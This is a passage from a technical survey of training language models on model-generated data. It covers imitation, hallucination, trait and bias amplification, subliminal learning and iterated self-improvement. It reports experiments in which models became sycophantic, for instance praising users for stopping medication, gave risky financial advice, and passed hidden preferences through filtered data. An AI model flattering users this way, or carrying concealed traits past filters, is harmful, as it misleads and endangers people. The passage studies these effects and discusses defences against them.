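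Training on the broad data seemed to work at first, because human raters found about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. The share of their answers written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and when ChatGPT used a list, they used one too 81% of the time, up from 13%. Raters without specialist knowledge often missed the factual errors in the answers.

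Scores on Natural Questions told a different story:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The researchers attribute drops like the one after broad training to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks, so the models may not have forgotten facts. The 6,000 examples in the narrow data could contain few of the facts in the test, so the gain from that data probably came largely from the models learning to retrieve and state facts they had already learned.

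Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation transfers style much more readily than knowledge or problem-solving ability, and that better base models would help more than additional imitation data. Later work on distillation has shown that a student model can gain more than style when the data concentrate on a difficult skill. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a model scored 39% on a benchmark after training on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts to write proofs about Rust programs, but only 15% after training on attempts that the weaker o4-mini produced through the same process. Style is unlikely to explain this difference, since a confident tone does little to help a model write a proof.

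Modern recipes such as Olmo 3's also use far more examples than the 2023 experiment, include the teachers' reasoning and start from much stronger base models. The experiment's conclusion is therefore too broad for current practice, but its warning about human ratings still applies, because raters can miss mistakes in a well-written answer.

### True answers that the student does not know

Gudibande and colleagues also raised the concern that a student trained on a stronger teacher's correct answers may learn to guess if it does not know the facts in them. For example, a student that has never learned the tax rules of a small country may copy the teacher's confident answer about them, and then answer just as confidently about other countries whose tax rules it does not know. Earlier studies summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) support this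 concern. They found that models gave more false answers as the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data increased, and that models answered unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar questions in that data had been answered.

Learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question 20 times, varying the examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

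The model learned the question format within one or two passes over the data, and accuracy on the untrained facts peaked at 93%. This accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not decline when the training data contained only known facts. The training answers came from Wikipedia, so these errors did not come from false data.

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations: that the model learns to guess, that it runs out of room for facts, and that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. Training on a million new facts reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they had codes. Since the number of facts and the type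 of answer were the same, neither guessing nor lack of room explains the difference well. Guessing may still affect questions that the model never knew how to answer, which this experiment did not measure.

In their mathematical account, the model stores each fact under an internal representation of its subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for places with similar representations, such as Milan. If M new facts have an average squared overlap q with an old fact, the chance of forgetting the old one increases with

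η√(Mq/d) / m.

Here η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and m is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival. The formula is meant to predict which facts are more at risk, not how many the model will lose. The results of an experiment with 10,000 new facts were consistent with the formula: accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points at four increasing levels of overlap.

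Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In self-distillation, the model first trains on known facts for one pass, and the researchers freeze a copy. Training then continues on all the facts with the loss

next-token loss + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ student),

where KL measures how far the student's token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. The other remedy updates only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. This also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

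Both remedies worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's training data. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Scores on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 38.8% before training to 50.5%, 52.3% and 47.2% respectively. Attention-only training could therefore suit a tax assistant that already knows the rules and needs to learn how to answer. One that must also learn this year's new thresholds would need self-distillation, or access to the rules when it answers.

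## Whether traits and opinions grow stronger from round to round

A training answer can be correct and still flatter the user, sound gloomy or lean towards one political side. The tax assistant might state the right deadline and then praise a user's reckless plan to deduct a family holiday. If the model that wrote its training data flatters users in one answer out of twenty, that share could rise with every round.

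A trait grows steadily only if something favors it in every round. Copying alone does not, so with the copier from the sampling example, flattery would stay at 5% on average. A low sampling temperature favors traits that are already common, because it makes likely answers even more likely. Preference training and selecting data by a preference score can favor rarer traits too.

### Seven implanted traits

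Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) The traits were sycophancy, misalignment in the form of risky financial advice, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical, effusive tone the researchers call "bliss", and pessimism about NVIDIA's share price.

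To implant a trait, the researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of model-written examples, and the resulting seed model wrote the data for the first round. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the trait score in any round from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This threshold excludes noise in the scores, but it also excludes slow growth, since a trait that gained two points per round would still fall short after seven rounds.

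In the SFT experiments, the models answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas. Each round restarted from the initial model, so only the data could carry the trait forward. Traits mostly persisted or faded in these chains, which used models with up to 70 billion parameters. The few cases of amplification depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when the seed model was trained on 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait had almost vanished by round six. Larger datasets of 250 or 1,000 answers per round kept the bliss trait roughly level, and in some chains it lasted 20 rounds without growing.

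The researchers also trained base models on synthetic documents that the previous model wrote from neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition. They tested three traits in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment.

Roe and colleagues then repeated cases of SFT amplification with new random seeds. The trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the original seed model, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained it. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some retrained seed models barely had the trait and so had little to amplify. Going from 14 to 16 seed examples could raise the hopelessness score from about 5 to over 40. With the original seed models, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats, so its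 amplification was not just an accident of one run.

### Preference training that continues from the last model

DPO gave a different result. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. All these experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, mostly with 40 to 160 pairs per round.

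When each round continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism and bliss grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back. When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stayed level.

Restarting matters because increases in a trait can otherwise compound from round to round. Suppose the tax assistant flatters users in 10% of its answers, and one round of DPO can multiply the odds of flattery by at most 1.5. If training continues from the last model, flattery can reach 56% after six rounds. If each round restarts, the model begins at 10% every time and flattery cannot exceed about 14%. Restarting offers less protection when a single round changes the model a lot. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, restarted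 models showed some growth with a constant learning rate and a larger dataset, but it stopped after the second round.

Continuing from the last model is not enough to cause amplification. It caused none when the researchers trained a model on its own synthetic documents. In the SFT repeats for hopelessness, the trait was amplified in 16 of 30 runs that continued from the last model and 20 of 30 that restarted. A likely reason is that SFT trains a model to match text it can already produce, while this form of DPO trains it to differ increasingly from the initial model. Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training. Their results support the narrower claim that it comes reliably from continual training on a preference that keeps favouring the trait.

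### The cost in coherence

Amplification usually made the text worse. In one SFT chain, the superstitious model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since an incoherent model is of little use and easy to spot.

Loss of coherence was the least effective deterrent in continual DPO, where coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became much shorter in the examples the researchers examined. It also failed as a deterrent in some SFT runs with sycophancy, where the models became repetitive but remained fluent while they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Real preference data could plausibly favour sycophancy too, because users may reward agreement.

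The experiments used small datasets, single-turn conversations and two model families. One model judged all the answers, and each trait was tested with only 12 questions. The traits were also artificial, and the initial model showed little of most of them, so restarting returned each chain to a model that mostly lacked the trait. A tendency that the initial model already has would come back with every restart.

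*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, a 2024 paper, studies such built-in tendencies and compares chains of models with human cultural evolution. It uses iterated learning, a theory of what happens when each learner learns from the previous learner's output. A learner's prior, its leaning before it sees any data, affects every round and can gradually outweigh the initial data. According to Roe and colleagues, the paper proves that, in its mathematical model, biases in the prior must grow, and it tests this with DPO on a preference for longer answers.

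### Political and gender bias

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, studied a political leaning that GPT-2 already had. They took 1,518 American political articles, divided equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and had GPT-2 continue each block of 64 tokens. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the resulting articles right-leaning and 47.9% centrist, leaving about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5%. They then trained the model on its own continuations for ten rounds, starting each round from the latest weights, and the right-leaning share grew further with all three text-generation methods they tested.

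The paper explains how balanced data can strengthen a political bias. Let b be the part of the model's weights that produces the bias, and g the gradient of the training loss. Training changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. If b · g is negative, this step moves the weights partly in the direction of b, and the bias grows. This can happen because the same weights also help predict something unrelated to politics. The condition is hard to use as a warning, since developers rarely know which weights produce a political bias.

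The text also deteriorated and was largely incoherent by round ten, so the classifier's labels for late rounds are less meaningful. Evidence from earlier rounds is more convincing. In a close reading of one article's continuations, the researchers found that criticism of Donald Trump's immigration policy had turned into praise by round four.

The 2024 version of the study reported that keeping 10% of the human articles in each round, or accumulating all earlier data, prevented both the growing bias and the decline in quality. The published version, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports instead that the bias kept growing even when these measures reduced the decline in quality. Keeping human data may therefore not stop political drift.

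A more recent experiment compared continuing with restarting for a bias found in pretrained models. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 27,752 human-written biographies, then on five rounds of generated ones, each beginning with the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography. They measured how unequally the model recognized the professions of men and women, and how strongly it favoured some gender stereotypes over others. In the table, higher values mean more bias on these two measures and better performance on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

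| Measure | Each round | Human text only | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession gap | Continues | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| | Restarts | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Stereotype score | Continues | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| | Restarts | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MMLU | Continues | 42.1 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 32.1 |
| | Restarts | 42.1 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 39.1 |

When training continued from the previous round's model, the stereotype score doubled over five rounds. When each round restarted training instead, bias rose in the first round and then fluctuated, which looks more like a one-time shift than a growing trait. Proskurina and colleagues emphasize that bias increased before the usual signs of model collapse appeared. This is true of the first round, but the continuously trained model later lost ten points on MMLU. Its perplexity, measured on each round's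 own training text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6, which would normally suggest improvement.

The pattern was less regular when the researchers prompted the model with three example biographies instead of an opening. In the continuing chain, the profession gap rose to 18.8 in round two and had returned to 13.5 by round five. Meanwhile, accuracy at recognizing professions fell from 80% to 72%, so a smaller gap can mean that a model has become worse for everyone.

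### People and models influencing each other

Human data can drift too if the people who write it have picked up opinions from a model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this could entrench false beliefs. For example, many users tell the tax assistant that a deduction is allowed, and the next version learns the claim from those conversations. The users then take the assistant's agreement as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats their own opinion, so the same evidence is counted again in each round.

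In their mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. The people make their own noisy observations, and also combine their beliefs with the language model's. Let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the language model's. The group settles on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

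With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. The threshold looks very low for a model with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. The formula also leaves out fact-checking and other ways a model might learn the truth.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, which discussed controversial topics from a Reddit forum. Another copy of the model summarized the agents' opinions and presented the summary as an authority's view. After 200 rounds, the agents' opinions on each topic had gathered near one extreme. No model was retrained in this simulation, so it tests whether opinions converge in conversation and provides little evidence about how training changes a model.

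Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations from one year and measured how varied users' messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. On their main measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a new model version. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety fell after such switches, but only two of the changes were statistically significant. New versions may also have changed what people used ChatGPT for, and the researchers call these results early-stage evidence.

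### Traits in data that never mention them

A generator's opinions can spread to a student model even after a developer deletes every example that expresses them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in Nature in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers prompt a teacher model to love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove any output that contains more than numbers and separators. A student trained on 10,000 of these lists never sees the prompt, yet may start to name the same animal as its favourite. In one of the paper's experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

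Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights. In simplified form, suppose fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount v. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv, where J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJv. The dot product of this step with v is proportional to |Jv|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved, including the changes that gave the teacher a preference for wolves. If the student has different starting weights, its J is different and this guarantee no longer holds.

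Researchers have disagreed about whether shared starting weights are essential to subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are, while *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says only that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the question with small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, comparing each student with controls trained on numbers from an untuned model. The second column gives the share of runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did. The third gives the median increase in the animal's probability in those runs.

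| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

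Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it was usually much weaker. Exceptions included a 61-point increase between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Transfer peaked at a medium size of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when training all the weights, so the effect is not limited to LoRA. The prompt used in testing also matters. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% without the system prompt used in training.

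### Consequences for filtering by content

A filter that examines one example at a time may miss the signal that passes a preference from teacher to student, because single examples may not contain it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawn at the frequencies of the first numbers in its lists, which removed any pattern within a list. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the original preference, and OLMo students acquired 5 to 36%. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in how often each number appeared across the whole dataset.

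Removing flattering answers from the tax assistant's training data could likewise leave some of the generator's tendency to flatter, although these experiments mostly tested preferences for animals. Restarting every round from the same base model limits the growth of traits, but it also keeps the teacher and student closely related, which makes hidden transfer more likely.

A teacher from another model family is usually less likely to pass on its traits, but Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered ordinary text. Paraphrasing the data can help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which this removed the signal. Developers can also test for a trait by comparing the student with a control trained on the same tasks with answers from a teacher that lacks the trait. These tests should also cover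 related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up preferences related to the teacher's.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, so there is no teacher-written text to filter. Tang and colleagues removed texts that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, the bear, but the preference still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a version of the method that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the training loss greatly reduced the transfer, though some remained when the teacher and student came from the same model.

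## Repeated training on answers that passed a correctness check

A program can check some of the tax assistant's answers, such as the tax due on a given income. If each round trains only on answers that pass, wrong amounts stay out of the data and accuracy usually rises for a few rounds. Meanwhile, the assistant may lose the ability to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally.

### The loop

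This kind of training goes back to two methods, STaR by Zelikman and colleagues (2022) and ReST-EM by Singh and colleagues (2023). The basic loop has four steps:

1. Collect problems with known final answers, or with tests that a correct program must pass. The problems stay the same in every round.
2. Have the current model write many solutions to each problem.
3. Keep the solutions that reach the right answer or pass the tests.
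4. Train on the solutions that remain, then go back to step 2 with the new model.

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) credits STaR with showing that repeatedly training a model on answers that passed a correctness check can help it solve increasingly difficult problems. The check usually covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer also gets into the data.

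Keeping only correct answers gives the model more training examples for the problems it already solves more often. Suppose the model solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1. With 50 attempts at each, the training data will contain about 25 solutions to the first and 5 to the second. With so few solutions to the second problem, unusual methods of solving it tend to be missing from the data.

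The average pass@1 for these two problems is 0.30. With 32 attempts, the model almost certainly solves the first and has a 97% chance of solving the second, so the average pass@32 is about 0.98. If training moves the two probabilities to 1 and 0, pass@1 rises to 0.50 and pass@32 falls to 0.50. The model then produces no correct answers to the second problem to train on, so later rounds cannot restore its ability to solve it.

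### Three loops on four benchmarks

Wu and colleagues tested three versions of the loop. Iterative SFT trains on the correct solutions. Iterative DPO trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The third version alternates between SFT and DPO. All three began with SFT on the benchmark's own training answers, and each later round continued training the model from the previous round.

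The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on four benchmarks: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs). The table shows Mistral's accuracy in percent after the first round and in the best round of each loop.

| Benchmark | First round | SFT | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
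| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Gains generally flattened or slightly reversed after four or five rounds. The table shows each loop's best round by test score, so every loop looks a little better than it would in practice. The best loop depended on the starting model. If more than half of the model's sampled answers were right, one of the loops with DPO worked best, and otherwise SFT usually did. This rule fits 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, all except Mistral on MATH.

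Wu and colleagues tested whether Mistral had learned to solve harder problems by looking at test problems it got wrong after the first round but right later. When they drew up to 64 answers to each problem from the first-round model, it solved nearly all of the problems at least once. They conclude that the loops mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. The evidence is weakest for CommonsenseQA, because 64 random guesses at a five-option question would almost always include the right answer.

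Mistral's solutions also became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations used in all three loops, among both correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers did not report these measurements for the other two models.

Results on new problems were mixed. After training on GSM8K, Mistral got worse at algebra problems from MATH with iterative SFT and the alternating loop, but better with iterative DPO. Wu and colleagues concluded that the DPO gain came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones, because the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. However, they measured the gap as a share of the accuracy on the easiest level, so it can widen even when accuracy improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the gap would grow from 75% to 78%.

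### Sharpening and the model's own judgement

Huang and colleagues (2025) describe self-improvement as sharpening, in which a model moves probability towards the better answers among those it can already give. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, give a formula for the ideal case with unlimited samples. If the model solves a problem with probability α, one round changes the probability of each solution to

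- old probability / α, if the solution is correct
- 0, if it is incorrect.

For the problem with α = 0.1, every correct solution becomes ten times as likely. The relative frequencies of the correct solutions stay the same, and any solution with zero probability stays at zero. In this ideal case, a single round would raise the success rate on every solvable problem to 100%. Real training takes several rounds and still falls short, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the limited number of samples.

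A model can also check its own answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, a 2026 study, a model samples several solutions and trains on those it accepts. How much this can help depends on the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model is better at recognizing right answers than at writing them. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then right answers make up 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, of what it accepts.

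If the assistant learns the accepted answers perfectly and its judgement stays the same, a second round adds nothing, because the only wrong answers it still gives are ones it would accept again. To improve further, it needs better judgement or an outside check. Liu and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap* by Song and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that self-improvement often reaches such a limit. A strict enough check can raise the limit. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports gains in code generation that accumulated from round to round.

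### The dispute over reinforcement learning

RL with checkable rewards works in a similar way, but it updates the model after each batch of problems and also learns from wrong answers. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and answer i gets the weight

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ,

where r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every answer in a group is wrong, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight answers per group, this happens 92% of the time for a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts.

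In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that current RL that rewards correct answers adds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

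Lucky guesses probably don't explain the difference. A program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance, and when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 hard GSM8K problems, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Reduced randomness explains only part of the difference, because the RL model still trailed at large k after the researchers raised its temperature to match the base model's entropy. The base model also gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, but the researchers tested this on only two problems.

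By contrast, a model distilled on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model even when both were allowed many attempts per problem. In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported that Magistral Medium, which was close to the best reasoning models of mid-2025, showed the same pattern as other RL-trained models. They left open whether larger-scale RL could overtake the starting model.

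Other researchers have found cases where RL extends the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study that achieved this with longer, carefully controlled training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) raised pass@k at large k by applying RL directly to models still in pretraining, whereas SFT followed by RL mainly concentrated the output.

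Cai and colleagues' own method is designed for problems on which every attempt fails. They first draw 256 answers to each problem to find the limit of what the model can solve. A teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems near that limit, the model trains on those solutions, and RL follows. Three rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

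Individual results differed widely from those averages. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks, by 24.5 points on one. Across the five models, the new method solved 226 of 538 previously unsolved cases, but 38 others went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a second set of 256 answers from the same model would also solve a slightly different set of problems. The teacher's solutions may also account for part of the gain, so the experiment doesn't show that RL alone extended the models' abilities.

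### Combining known skills

RL can make a model solve new problems just by making familiar steps more reliable. Suppose a tax calculation has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole calculation about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training on shorter calculations raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the whole calculation 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that RL builds new lines of reasoning out of sub-tasks the model can already solve.

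Some experiments support this. According to Qu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models the functions f and g separately, then used RL to teach them the combination f(g(x)). *TimeThink* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about time series. RL improved its scores on the separate skills by 0.10 on average and on one group of combined questions by 0.18. The SFT data had not shown how to combine the skills for that group.

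Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, got a negative result in a setting where they could control what the model had seen. Each task gave the model three pairs of number grids, and it had to write a program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second, using a language with 119 basic operations. Qwen3-8B could not do this before fine-tuning. After SFT on 450 one-step programs, it solved none of 500 two-step tasks in 512 attempts at each, and RL left pass@64 at 1% or below.

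Adding two-step programs to the SFT data improved pass@64 on two-step tasks much more than RL did. With 100 programs, pass@64 averaged 18.3% after SFT. RL starting from one of these models added 2.1 points, but the advantage had disappeared by 512 attempts. With 250 programs, pass@64 averaged 33.6% after SFT, and RL brought no detectable improvement.

The examples also had to require two steps. When every two-step program had a one-step equivalent, pass@64 stayed at 1% or below. It reached 6.9% when the programs needed two steps but the grids in the prompt didn't always rule out a one-step solution. All these training programs were correct, so a correctness check would not have identified the useful ones.

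*Select and Improve* (2026) also found that RL improved a model's ability to chain calculations only if the SFT data contained some chains, and noted that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the basic skills from the RL data. Putting the skills back one at a time did not help much with longer combinations, but putting back examples that combined them did.

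Qu suggests that the results differ because the starting models differ. RL can strengthen complete solutions that the model occasionally finds, but if the model has the separate skills and never produces a complete solution, RL has nothing to reward. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every separate skill failed to improve under RL. A modest number of examples combining the skills made large gains possible.

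This fits most of the evidence, although "never" depends on the number of attempts, because a finite sample can't show whether a solution is impossible or just very rare. For the tax assistant, a few worked examples that combine residence and pension rules could help more than many extra rounds of practice.

### Easy-to-hard curricula

Developers can also start with problems that the model sometimes solves and move to harder ones as it improves. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) shows in theory why this helps. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts, but it completes a 5-step block once in 32. If the curriculum is built from such blocks, the starting model only has to succeed on the blocks.

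Liu and colleagues analyse when repeated training on checked answers keeps improving a model. Leaving out a small correction, they show that accuracy after a round is very likely to be at least

1 − γ − K/√(n × x).

Here x is the model's current accuracy and n is the number of problems. The model attempts each problem once, so the expected number of solutions that pass the check is n × x. γ is the share of problems on which the model does much worse than average, and K is a constant. A more accurate model produces more training data, which makes the next model more accurate still, but the guaranteed accuracy never reaches 100%.

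With γ = 0.05, K = 10 and 2,000 problems, a model that starts at 30% accuracy has a guaranteed accuracy of 54% after one round, 65% after two and 67% after three, and the guarantee levels off near 68%. For a model that starts at 6%, the guaranteed accuracy drops to 4% because too few solutions pass the check. Models that start above 68% are also not guaranteed to improve.

Experiments showed the same pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after three rounds on GSM8K and on easy exercises from DeepMind Mathematics, a set of generated problems.

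| Model | GSM8K | Easy exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 → 2.7 | 18.9 → 36.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.1 → 20.2 | 74.0 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.5 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 38.6 → 43.8 | 97.9 → 96.7 |

The smallest model did not improve on GSM8K, where it started at 3%, and the largest did not improve on the easy exercises, where it started at 98%. The GSM8K scores are far below the 93% that Olmo 3 Think reached, so the models probably answered without long reasoning. Results also depended on the amount of data. With 600 problems per round instead of 2,400, Qwen3 8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5%. With 2,400 problems and up to 16 attempts at each, it reached 32.9%.

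Liu and colleagues tested the order of difficulty by training Qwen3 8B for three rounds on ten kinds of exercise. One schedule used the same mixture of easy, medium and hard problems in every round. Another used only easy problems in the first round, medium ones in the second and hard ones in the third. Several others blended these two schedules. A blend did best on nine of the ten kinds of exercise, beating the constant mixture by up to 17 points. The schedule that fully separated the difficulty levels did worse than the constant mixture on four of the ten. The researchers left out kinds of exercise where the schedule made a difference of less than one point, so the typical benefit is smaller than these ten suggest.

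### Learning from unchecked programs

A model can sometimes improve by training on its own answers with no correctness check. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. This method, simple self-distillation, differs from the one Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts.

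All six models tested improved on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 42.4% to 55.3% at pass@1 and from 53.5% to 71.6% at pass@5. The larger gain at pass@5 suggests its solutions did not become less varied. Even at its best temperature setting, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 11.8 points below the trained version. The other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points at pass@1.

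Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the name of a variable the program has just defined. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable because they begin different solutions. Sampling at a low temperature avoids mistakes at locks but reduces variety at forks, and a high temperature does the reverse. Sampling the training data at a raised temperature while discarding unlikely tokens teaches the model to avoid mistakes at locks and keep several options open at forks.

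Small improvements in accuracy at locks add up over a whole program. If programs have 100 locks each and the model gets each lock right 99% of the time, 37% of programs will have no mistakes at locks. At 99.9% accuracy, 90% will. Much of the tail here consists of errors, unlike in the tax example, where cutting the tail removed valuable rare cases.

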